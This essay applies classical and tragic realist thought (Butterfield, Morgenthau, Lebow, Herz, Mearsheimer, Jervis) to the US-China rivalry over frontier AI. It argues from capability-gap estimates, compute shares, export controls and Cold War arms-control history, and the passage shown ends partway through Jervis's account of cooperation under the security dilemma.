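# Tragic realism and the case for mutual restraint in US-China competition over frontier AI

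## The rivalry over frontier AI and the terms used to describe it

Tragic realism is a strand of thought about international politics, with roots in writers such as Thucydides and Hans Morgenthau, that emphasizes how fear and misjudgement lead powerful states into disasters they did not intend. Its adherents counsel prudence. This bears on whether the United States and China, which do not trust each other, can have good reason to hold back on artificial intelligence (AI), a technology both consider decisive. Companies in the two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. A common view in Washington is that neither country should hold back, because whoever does will lose. A tragic realist would reply that racing also has losers, possibly on both sides, and that holding back together may be the more hard-headed course.

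### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to keep changing. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score in March 2023, at 126, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154. *Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run such systems. Analysts often measure it in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

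In the study of international relations, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. It does not imply disorder. A company that breaks a contract can be sued, but if the United States or China broke an agreement on AI, the other would have only its own means of responding.

Under anarchy, states face the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. The naval race before the First World War is the usual example. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, which its leaders presented as protection for German trade and a deterrent against British attack. Britain imported much of its food by sea and could not treat a strong fleet across the North Sea as harmless, so it built more and better battleships, and Germany built more in reply. Both countries spent heavily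 without becoming safer. Historians still argue over how defensive Germany's aims were, and British ministers could not be sure at the time. That uncertainty is a large part of why the dilemma is hard to escape.

*Mutual restraint* means reciprocal limits that rivals accept on what they build or how they use it, whether by treaty, informal understanding or matched unilateral steps. *Arms control* is narrower. It means limits on weapons that rivals agree to while remaining rivals, whereas disarmament aims to abolish weapons.

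### Where the competition stood in late 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the strongest public models in late 2026. Their main Chinese competitors were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba. The Chinese companies usually release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, while the American leaders keep their best models closed.

The most useful estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind the leading ones are given in months, measured by the age of the leading model that a newer Chinese model can only match. Epoch AI publishes such estimates, as does CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has compared open and closed models on cyberattack skills, and Clark (2026) quotes the results in *Import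 AI 465*.

| Period | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models against the US frontier, many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the US frontier, many tests | about 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of any country against closed ones | 4 months on average |
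| July 2026 | AISI, quoted by Clark | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed. Then, in mid-July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios based its headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on Kimi's wins over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the visible part of websites and apps.

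The headline went too far. A week after the release, the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 of these tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. These were preliminary tests of one skill, but a model can evidently match the frontier in web design while trailing well behind it in cyberattacks, which armies and intelligence services care about more.

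The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave the difference between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7% in April. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record, so the two figures probably use different measures. A small difference in test scores can also be consistent with a lag of several months.

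The latest news suggests that AI development in China is slowing. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (26 November 2026), Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. The anonymous sources describe schedules, not test results, so it is too early to call this a widening gap.

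The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that one of Huawei's large data centres, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

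America's large lead in chips has, surprisingly, given it a lead of only months in capability. This is partly because a frontier model depends on how much compute one project can concentrate, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out, and American companies divide theirs among many competing projects and other uses. Smuggling also helps China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025, roughly a third of its total, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

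Chinese developers also economise by distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of the method. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation harder, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed their safeguards for part of Z.AI's delay.

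### Export controls and stated aims

The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them, but its policy has wavered. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on some chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now review applications to export these chips to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The revision capped shipments of any such product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

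In November 2026 the department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which gave them computing power without having to import the chips. Under the rule of 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to any data centre, regardless of location, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's legal guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in the government's unit of chip performance, is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

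Analysts disagree on whether the controls are wise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* supports them, arguing that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues against them on the grounds that DeepSeek built strong models anyway, China retaliated by restricting rare earths, and the policy has blocked work on common safety rules. The figures on compute favour the case for controls, while those on capability lend some support to the case against. The controls also fit the security dilemma, since American officials defend them as protection against a hostile military and Chinese officials have good reason to see them as an attempt to hold their country down.

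American leaders have described their aims in AI in terms of winning. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites President Trump, who treated AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership", and Vice President Vance, who told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese officials have also talked about safety, and at the Paris summit they presented a new network of AI safety organisations. The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI at summits in 2026.

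### Why "arms race" fits only partly

Politicians and journalists often call the US-China competition over frontier AI an arms race, but most scholars who have looked closely are reluctant to. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found a tendency to reject the phrase for the competition as a whole. The main reason is that AI, unlike a missile, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. The same scholars accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

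Pascal and Hwang (2019) made a similar case early on in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*. They described machine learning as a toolbox, good for anything from recognising objects to composing symphonies, and asked what it would mean for a country to win at it. That question has held up better than their forecast that AI would bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future. The forecast is hard to reconcile with models that can work through most of a network attack unaided.

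Frontier AI also differs from Cold War missiles in who owns it. Governments ordered the missiles, paid for them and could stop buying them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A president who agreed to limit frontier AI would therefore have to limit private firms, some of which use the rivalry as an argument against limits. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". He argues that such talk persuades governments to give up safety rules for a lead that lasts only months, which he considers a bad trade.

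It may be a good bargain if a few months are enough. The phrase "arms race" covers two kinds of contest, and the difference matters a great deal for restraint. The superpowers' missile race was mostly a race for numbers. The side with fewer missiles could still retaliate, so a small lead was not decisive, and negotiators could agree on a ceiling and count the missiles. The wartime effort to build the first atomic bomb was a race for a breakthrough, in which even a small lead could be decisive. Game theorists model the two contests differently for this reason.

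Competition over frontier AI has features of both an arms race and a race with a finish line. Companies stockpile chips much as states once stockpiled warheads, and a cap on chips is conceivable. But according to The Cairo Review's essay, many people in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly any intellectual work that people can, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage". If they are right, an agreement would be fragile, since a modest violation might decide the whole contest. So far, rivals have matched each new American model within months, which is evidence against this belief, but that pattern may not hold for systems that can do much of the work of designing their successors. The belief is dangerous even if it is false. The essay warns that either government might attack data centres if it thought the other was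 close, or that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

### Where restraint would apply, and who doubts it

The case for mutual restraint concerns the training, deployment and military use of the most capable AI systems, because these activities could endanger the other country or escape the control of both. Most of the competition between the United States and China, including in industrial robots, patents and consumer apps, does not call for restraint because one country's gain does the other little harm.

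Views on whether rivals can restrain themselves in frontier AI depend partly on what one thinks drives states. Structural realists hold that the absence of world government and the distribution of power drive state behaviour, whatever leaders are like. Liberal theorists explain cooperation and conflict by institutions, trade and the domestic character of states. Classical realists explain politics by power, fear and human fallibility, and judge a policy by its consequences. Tragic realism is a reading of classical realism that emphasises the harm that capable and often well-meaning states bring on themselves. Few writers on AI use the label, so the tragic realist case for restraint must draw on older classical realist texts and on recent authors who reason in the same way.

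## What classical realists mean by tragedy and prudence

Classical realists reserve the word "tragedy" for disasters that people help to bring on themselves while pursuing reasonable or even admirable aims, as heroes do in Greek drama. They disagree about why states do this. Better understanding might prevent some wars if rivals fight because they misread each other, but it will help much less if their interests really clash. John Mearsheimer, a structural realist, instead uses "tragedy" for the pressure the international system puts on states to compete, whatever their leaders want.

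### Fear, conflict and a community that nations cannot build

The English historian Herbert Butterfield located the tragedy in fear. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people see only the enemy's sins during a war. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had set them against each other. Butterfield thought ordinary greed and stubbornness were enough to produce a terrible war, even if no terrible criminal started it. He did not think anyone was innocent, and he accepted that perfect saints would hardly have fought these wars. He pointed to a nineteenth-century writer who foresaw an age of great wars without knowing which country would be the chief offender.

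QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), which compares Butterfield with other realists of his generation, explains the predicament. Two states would both rather avoid war, but each fears the other and cannot see its intentions, so each comes to believe that war is inevitable and acts accordingly. Butterfield called this "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described life without government as a war of all against all. The idea is close to the security dilemma. Butterfield traced this fear to universal human sin and had little faith in institutional remedies such as international conferences, where he thought the same tragedy would play out.

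His account fits 1914 much better than 1939, because Hitler had no peaceful intentions for his neighbours to overlook. Hans Morgenthau had personal reasons to doubt that hostility is mostly a misunderstanding. Lebow's *The Tragic Vision of Politics* reports that Morgenthau was the only Jewish pupil at his school in Coburg, which in 1929 became the first German town to elect a Nazi majority to its council. He emigrated to the United States, lost family members in the Holocaust, and became the most influential realist of the post-war years.

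In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), Morgenthau placed the tragedy in conflict itself, which he considered part of the nature of things. He thought people want power over one another, in families and clubs as well as in states, and that no discovery will change this. He rejected the Enlightenment belief that reason would do for society what it had done for engineering. He argued that we already have all the facts about war and peace but are no nearer to a solution, since a man is likely to follow his interests and emotions even when he knows a different course would be better. In *The Intellectual and Moral Dilemma of History* (1960), he added the paradox that people understand stars and cells, which they did not make, better than the societies they did make.

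This is bleaker than Butterfield's view, but it still leaves statesmen useful work. Morgenthau thought that "temporary and precarious" measures could hold back the forces that lead to war, but that each generation would have to renew those measures. By his standard, an arms agreement that lasts fifteen years and then collapses might be a decent result, though it would be a failure to anyone who expected it to end the rivalry.

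The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr saw tragedy in a task that people must attempt but cannot complete. Writing in 1944, he considered a world community the most urgent need of his time, because modern technology had tied nations so closely together, but he thought nations were too selfish to create one. He called such a community both "man's final necessity and possibility" and "his final impossibility", as quoted in QOSHE's essay. The British scholar E. H. Carr saw tragedy in the fact that an ideal stops being an ideal once an institution embodies it, so people must destroy it in the name of a new one.

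Niebuhr was more hopeful about politics than this sounds. He saw that a nation's self-interest sometimes coincides with the general welfare, and he thought statesmen should build on those cases. He also asked powerful nations to remember that their strength can look dangerous to outsiders, which they find hard to do.

### Hubris and the Sicilian expedition

Richard Ned Lebow, a scholar of international relations at King's College London, has done the most to put tragedy at the centre of classical realism. He focuses more on how success affects strong states than on mutual fear. In *What is Classical Realism?*, Lebow (2024) argues that great powers are usually their own worst enemies. A weak state has to be cautious because others will punish its mistakes. A powerful state faces fewer outside limits, and the successes that made it powerful encourage its leaders to overestimate how far they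 can control events. They come to believe they are exempt from the rules that bind other states, and they stake their resources and reputation on risky ventures. Because of this overconfidence, or *hubris*, Lebow concludes that a state needs self-restraint in direct proportion to its power.

His main example is ancient Athens, as described by Thucydides, an Athenian general and historian of the city's war with Sparta (431–404 BC). In 415 BC, during a lull in that war, the Athenian assembly debated sending a fleet to Sicily, where an ally had asked for help against its neighbours. According to Thucydides, most Athenians had little idea of the island's size or population. The general Nicias warned that they would be leaving enemies behind in Greece to make new ones overseas. When this failed, he tried to deter them by describing how large a force they would need. This made the assembly more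 enthusiastic. It voted for the larger force, and the fleet grew from a planned 60 ships to more than 130. Two years later, after Athens had sent a second fleet to rescue the first, the Sicilian city of Syracuse and its allies destroyed nearly the whole expedition and held thousands of survivors in stone quarries.

Lebow sees the expedition as the end of a longer change in how Athens ruled. Athens had once treated its allies generously and respected Greek custom, so they followed it with some willingness. After the statesman Pericles died, it relied more and more on force. The politician Cleon told the assembly that the empire was a despotism resting on fear, and in 416 BC Athenian envoys told the people of Melos, a small island, that the world was divided into rulers and subjects. An empire that rests on fear has to keep demonstrating its power, so it has to keep expanding, which no state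 can do forever. Each step made sense to the Athenians, but they ended up with more burdens and fewer friends.

This reading has two difficulties. First, Thucydides wrote in one passage that the expedition failed less because Athens had misjudged its enemy than because politicians at home were fighting for the leadership and did not support the army properly. On that view, better management might have saved it. Second, the reading may rely on hindsight. Athens had taken large risks before and won, notably against Persia, and historians tend to call a gamble hubris only when it fails. Lebow partly meets this objection with a warning sign that is visible in advance. He would expect trouble when leaders stop justifying their power to others and start describing it as a plain fact. This sign is useful, but we cannot tell from one famous case how often it is right.

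### Can rivals recognise each other's fear?

A state could in principle correct its own hubris. Mutual fear is harder to escape because it involves two governments, and classical realists have disagreed about whether they can escape it. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, around the time Butterfield was developing a very similar idea. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, describes how their views differed. In a 1951 book, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their suspicion of each other. Herz thought that two adversaries could each come to see the other's apparent hostility as a defensive response to their own behaviour.

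Suppose that one country builds missiles because it fears its neighbour. The neighbour's leaders know they have no plans to attack, so they conclude that the missiles are meant for aggression. To recognise the other country's fear, they would have to see themselves as frightening, and knowing their own intentions gives them little reason to. Butterfield thought that historians usually reach this understanding years later, when passions have cooled. Herz thought that statesmen could reach it early enough to act on it, and that knowing about the security dilemma would help them.

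Neither position is easy to prove, but Butterfield's is easier to refute, since a single clear case of rivals recognising each other's fear would disprove the claim that they never can. The end of the Cold War is the obvious candidate, and the 2008 article examines how far it supports Herz. But even a clear case would show only that such recognition is possible. If the rivals did recognise each other's fear at the end of the Cold War, they did so only after four decades and several crises in which a misreading could have been fatal. After the Cold War, Herz himself increasingly doubted that the United States could ease the security dilemma.

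Recognising fear also carries the risk that a government will decide its rival is merely frightened when the rival wants to expand. British and French leaders made roughly this mistake about Germany in the 1930s. So a policy of reassurance needs some protection against this mistake, such as limits that can be checked or forces that remain strong enough if the other side cheats.

Morgenthau's position suggests a way around the dispute. He distrusted any policy that depends on reading motives, and in *Six Principles of Political Realism* (Morgenthau, 1978) he asked whether we really know our own motives, let alone other people's. He preferred to ask what a state's interests are, given its power and situation. If he was right, rivals do not have to settle whether the other is fearful or aggressive before agreeing on anything. They may be able to see that a particular outcome would ruin both,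 and act on that while still distrusting each other. Leaders would have to do much less than Herz asked of them, but the approach works only where such an outcome exists.

### Prudence

Tragic realists conclude that statesmen need *prudence*, not that they are helpless. Morgenthau defined prudence as "the weighing of the consequences of alternative political actions" and ranked it as the supreme virtue in politics. His reasons were partly moral. He argued that a private person may choose to do what is right even if the world perishes, but a government has no right to make that choice for the people in its care, so it must consider what would follow from each option.

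This passage is now the best-known part of Morgenthau's textbook *Politics Among Nations*, but it was not in the first edition of 1948. Cristol (2009), in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau?*, notes that the six principles first appeared as an introduction to the second edition, and argues that reading them on their own has caused much misunderstanding of classical realism.

One of Morgenthau's examples is whether Western governments should have dealt with the Communist government of China after it came to power in 1949. He separated the moral question of whether that government's nature and policies agreed with Western principles from the political question of how each course of action would affect the interests and power on each side. He thought the political test might well have led to the conclusion that it was wiser not to deal with Beijing, but he objected to skipping that test and letting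 the moral answer decide. Prudence in this sense is a way of reaching decisions, and it can lead to either a friendly or a hostile policy.

Prudence is therefore different from caution. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to satisfy Hitler with concessions, was cautious and well-intentioned, but Morgenthau used his policy as a standard example of failure. Lebow notes Morgenthau's complaint that the Western democracies of the 1930s relied on pacts and declarations instead of keeping up their military strength or uniting against the threat. A prudent government may have to arm, form alliances or threaten war when waiting would be more dangerous.

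For the same reason, prudence allows for military power, which Morgenthau considered a necessary safeguard that law could not replace. Yet he became a prominent critic of the American war in Vietnam, which he expected to fail and to cost the United States influence. He had earlier warned American leaders that morality alone could not guide foreign policy. By the time of the war, in Lebow's account, he thought they had overlearned this lesson about power and gone to the opposite extreme.

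Prudence is hardest to distinguish from the mere calculation of advantage, because Morgenthau's definition sounds like calculation. But Lebow shows that Morgenthau believed moral rules place an "absolute barrier" in front of some ends and means, so that governments refuse to consider them even when they would be useful. Morgenthau also rejected the idea that good ends justify any means, because he thought nobody can know the long-run consequences of an action. Lebow concludes that Morgenthau's ethics rested on duties rather than results, although Morgenthau never said so.

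That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a definition of prudence as weighing consequences. One way to do so is for a government to use moral rules to exclude some options and prudence to choose among those that remain. Even then, it can weigh only likely consequences. Lebow quotes Morgenthau's modest view that a theory of politics can estimate what will probably follow from one choice compared with another. Elsewhere, Morgenthau described realism as aiming at the lesser evil instead of the absolute good.

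The emphasis on interests serves the same purpose, though it sounds cold. Zambernardi reads Morgenthau's phrase "interest defined in terms of power" as a way to encourage prudence. Leaders who see a foreign quarrel as good against evil will find compromise shameful and total victory necessary. If they see it as a clash of interests instead, they can ask what the other side needs, what it could live with, and which of their own aims are worth the sacrifice.

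Prudence does not by itself favour restraint, however. An American official who believes that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage can weigh the consequences in good faith and decide to race. Showing that this official is mistaken requires evidence about the likely results of racing and of holding back. Classical realism gives some reasons to expect that powerful states will underestimate the danger of racing, but it cannot provide that evidence.

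### Lebow's dispute with Kirshner

Scholars do not agree that all of this belongs to classical realism. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner tried to revive the tradition in *An Unwritten Future* (2022), and Lebow's 2024 article is a hostile review of that book. Lebow mainly objects that Kirshner never defines classical realism, even though the title of one chapter is the question of what it is. He says Kirshner comes closest when contrasting it with structural realism and with theories that treat states as highly rational. On this account, classical realists pay more attention to uncertainty, politics and chance, and are more modest about abstract theory.

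Lebow calls this a "thin" version. He thinks it leaves out classical realism's ethical purpose, its tragic view of life and its belief that great powers bring about their own ruin. He also accuses Kirshner of reading Thucydides as a modern theorist of anarchy and the balance of power. Lebow argues that Thucydides showed anarchy resulting from the war rather than causing it. Kirshner concentrates on fear and interest, whereas Lebow gives great weight to honour, which he considers the main force in the United States and China's present contest for first place.

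Kirshner and Lebow also disagree about who belongs to the tradition. Both include Morgenthau and the French thinker Raymond Aron. Kirshner adds Carr, whom Lebow regards as a Marxist, and Robert Gilpin, whom Lebow places close to the structural realists. Lebow faults Kirshner for leaving out Herz.

This disagreement is substantive. Kirshner's emphasis on uncertainty would make a reader sceptical of confident forecasts, whether they predict that a rival will win unless one races or that racing will end in disaster. The duty of self-restraint comes from Lebow's version, and tragic realism as a separate strand largely depends on it.

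Lebow acknowledges that much of the tradition is a later construction. He believes he coined the term "classical realism" around 2000. Morgenthau never used it, seldom referred to Thucydides, and named Nietzsche and Max Weber as his most direct influences. That doesn't make the ideas wrong, but an argument about restraint has to rest on the reasons these thinkers gave, rather than on an appeal to what "the classical realists" believed for 2,400 years.

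### How nuclear weapons changed the argument about arms

Morgenthau's reasons were at first discouraging for anyone who wanted to limit weapons. He argued that people acquire arms because they think they may have to fight, rather than fighting because they have arms. An agreement to disarm therefore leaves the underlying quarrel unresolved, and that quarrel will lead the parties to break the agreement or find other weapons. In a lecture at Harvard around 1960, as reported by The Harvard Crimson, he said that unsolved political conflicts made any meaningful step towards disarmament impossible, and that conferences on the subject had become "a kind of ritual". States could disarm only once they no longer feared each other, when they would have much less need to.

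Critics thought the atomic bomb had made this kind of wisdom useless. *Arms and the Man*, a polemic published in Dissent in the early 1960s, mocked the realists for explaining every problem by precedent when nuclear weapons had none. It cited new ideas against them, including that weapons had become a source of tension rather than a reflection of it. If this is right, the causation Morgenthau described can run the other way, and limiting weapons may reduce that tension.

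The charge was unfair to Morgenthau, who had already begun to change his mind. He had been writing about the hydrogen bomb since 1950, and in the same Harvard lecture he called atomic weapons the only revolutionary fact in international relations since the beginning of history. In *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy*, Morgenthau (1964) compared the change to the passage from antiquity to the Middle Ages. He argued that people still thought and acted as if the old conditions held.

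Morgenthau argued that states had always used war, or the threat of it, to get something they wanted, and that the damage was usually small enough that the winner still gained. A nuclear war between the superpowers would leave nothing worth winning. *The Harvard Crimson* quotes him as saying that "there is no rationality in destroying ourselves as well as the enemy." Having more force therefore no longer meant being able to use it. Majia (2013), in *nuclear war and deterrence*, quotes Morgenthau's statement of this paradox, that the better armed a nation is, "the less is it able to use that force".

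In an ordinary arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither has much reason to accept a limit. Once a war would destroy both sides, each has an interest in preventing it, even without goodwill, trust or agreement about anything else. Morgenthau called this a "community of interests", arising from a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean. The United States and the Soviet Union could share this interest while still disagreeing about Germany, communism and other matters.

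This common interest supports some limits on arms, but Morgenthau still held out little hope for total disarmament. He hoped for a balance in which neither side could destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. A government in that position does not have to fire first for fear of losing its weapons, and it gains little from adding more because it can already retaliate. Keeping the quantity of arms within reasonable bounds then becomes what he called a "realistic aim". He saw some promise in the suspended Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests because they showed that both sides were able and willing to reach limited technical agreements.

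He was less helpful on how each side would check that the other was complying. Asked about the American position, he said that anyone who wanted effective inspection either desired a utopia or did not want disarmament at all. This was too pessimistic as a general rule, because it did not allow for ways of checking without inspectors roaming freely through a country, though it may have been fair about such inspectors in the Soviet Union.

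Morgenthau did not expect governments to follow the logic just because it was sound. One of the four paradoxes in his 1964 article is that the superpowers pursued a nuclear arms race while trying to stop it. In a footnote he cited a historian's description of Europe before the First World War. From 1872 to 1913, governments spent all they could on their armies, but the armies' relative strength ended up about the same and everyone felt much less secure. The old habits of thought were already failing then, and nuclear weapons made them more dangerous.

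Morgenthau also made a moral argument about nuclear war in his 1961 essay *Death in the Nuclear Age*, part of which is reproduced in Arms Control Wonk (2018). He wrote that a soldier's sacrifice has meaning because the soldier chooses death over life. Mass destruction takes away that choice, so a nuclear war would deprive death of its meaning. This argument helps explain why he put nuclear war in a different class from the evils he thought statesmen had to accept, though it does not settle how many missiles a government should build.

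Morgenthau did not trust arms limits to be enough in the long run. Lebow describes how Morgenthau, who had ridiculed plans for world government, was by 1958 calling for a form of political organisation beyond the nation-state, because no single state could control nuclear weapons. Morgenthau never explained how rivals who could not agree on inspection would agree on such an organisation. His more practical advice was to gain time through restraint and partial accommodation, and he thought the outcome would depend more on the moral quality of leaders than on the nuclear balance.

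Herz reached a similar view for different reasons. He had argued in the 1950s that a state earned its people's loyalty by protecting them behind a hard shell of defensible borders, and that bombers and nuclear weapons had pierced this shell, so no government could still keep its people safe by its own strength alone. In *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place*, his answer is that the superpowers should understand their security dilemma and compete less because of it. Morgenthau's argument shows why enemies might want limits, and Herz's suggests how they might reduce their fear of each other enough to agree on them. Herz's argument is the more doubtful one, for the reasons Butterfield gave.

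By the early 1970s Morgenthau was somewhat encouraged. According to Lebow, he noted in the fifth edition of his textbook that both superpowers had become more careful, and that their acceptance of the existing borders in Europe had for practical purposes ended the Cold War. The first agreements to limit strategic nuclear arms, known as SALT, date from the same years. The timing fits his original claim that arms follow politics at least as well as his later one about common danger, since the rivals limited their weapons while they were settling the dispute over Europe. But his optimism was guarded. Miyashita's bibliography of his work lists an October 1973 article entitled *The Danger of Détente*.

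## How structural realists explain the AI race

Structural realists can explain an AI race without assuming that anyone in Washington or Beijing is arrogant or confused, because they ask what any sensible government would do in the same position. *Offensive realists*, of whom John Mearsheimer at the University of Chicago is the best known, hold that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because only dominance makes them safe. *Defensive realists* hold that states mainly seek security and often lose it by seeking dominance. Offensive realism points to a race, while defensive realists think that whether states race depends on circumstances, and most of the useful argument is about which circumstances matter.

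### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Mearsheimer, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the closing chapter of the 2014 edition of his main book, starts from five assumptions:

- States are the key actors in world politics, and no authority stands above them.
- All states have some ability to attack others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- Survival is every state's most important goal.
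- States are rational, meaning reasonably good at choosing strategies that help them survive.

None of these assumptions requires a state to be aggressive, yet together they produce competition. A state has reason to fear a well-armed rival if there is even a small chance that the rival has hostile plans. It also has no one to call for help, which Mearsheimer calls the "9-1-1" problem after the American emergency number. The safest course is to be much stronger than anyone else, so great powers look for chances to gain power and to stop others from gaining it. Mearsheimer doubts that any country can dominate the world, because armies cannot easily cross oceans to subdue a distant great power. The most a state can hope for is to dominate its own region and prevent a rival from dominating another.

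Mearsheimer was writing about armies and economic growth, but the reasoning carries over to AI. American officials cannot know what China would do with a decisive lead, and today's Chinese leaders cannot answer for whoever governs in ten years. Chinese officials have the same problem with the United States. The possibility of hostility is enough to make either government compete if it also thinks it could not recover from falling behind. Mearsheimer counts a government's freedom to make its own decisions as part of survival, so a country could fail to survive in this sense without losing any territory.

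AI also worsens the problem by making a rival's strength harder to judge. Mearsheimer thinks that military capabilities are fairly easy to measure because they consist mostly of objects that outsiders can count. Outsiders can count data centres, but they cannot easily see what an unreleased model can do. A government then has to guess at its rival's strength as well as its intentions, and a cautious government will guess high.

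Structural realists think arms agreements are hard to reach, even when both countries would be better off, because each also cares about who gains more. China has a reason to refuse a freeze on frontier AI that would preserve the American lead, and the United States has a reason to refuse a deal that would let China catch up first. Mearsheimer still holds this view. India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, a summary of his 2026 article of the same name, quotes him as saying that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". He expects this competition to continue for the next fifty years, even though he does not expect China to overtake the United States in that time.

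American policy fits the theory well. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". Three days later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global plan for governing AI and a new international body for cooperation (NIPP, 2026). This seems to contradict Mearsheimer's theory, but he could reply that the weaker side naturally favours rules that would slow the leader. However, if both racing and offers of cooperation count as competition, the theory is hard to test.

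In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies. Anarchy, the lack of a world government, cannot explain the second race, because most of those companies are American and answer to a government that could limit them at any time.

### Cooperation as self-help

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, shared much of this starting point but thought that anarchy leaves more room for cooperation. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) compared two games. In the *stag hunt*, which he took from Rousseau, the hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to leave is fear that somebody else will, which makes this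 an *assurance game*. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Trust is enough to solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a player who is certain of the other's restraint will take advantage of it.

Jervis then asked what makes cooperation more likely, and gave most weight to how badly a state would be hurt if its rival cheated. A state that can survive a broken agreement can wait to see what its rival does, whereas a fragile one must react to the first ambiguous sign. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was mainly about this kind of vulnerability. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that letting the Russians build the bomb first would make catastrophe almost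 certain. Officials now argue about superintelligence in nearly the same terms. Jervis also recommended breaking a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it has not.

The severity of the security dilemma also depends on military technology. It is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, partly because its generals wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. Where defence is easier and looks different from attack, countries can protect themselves without frightening each other.

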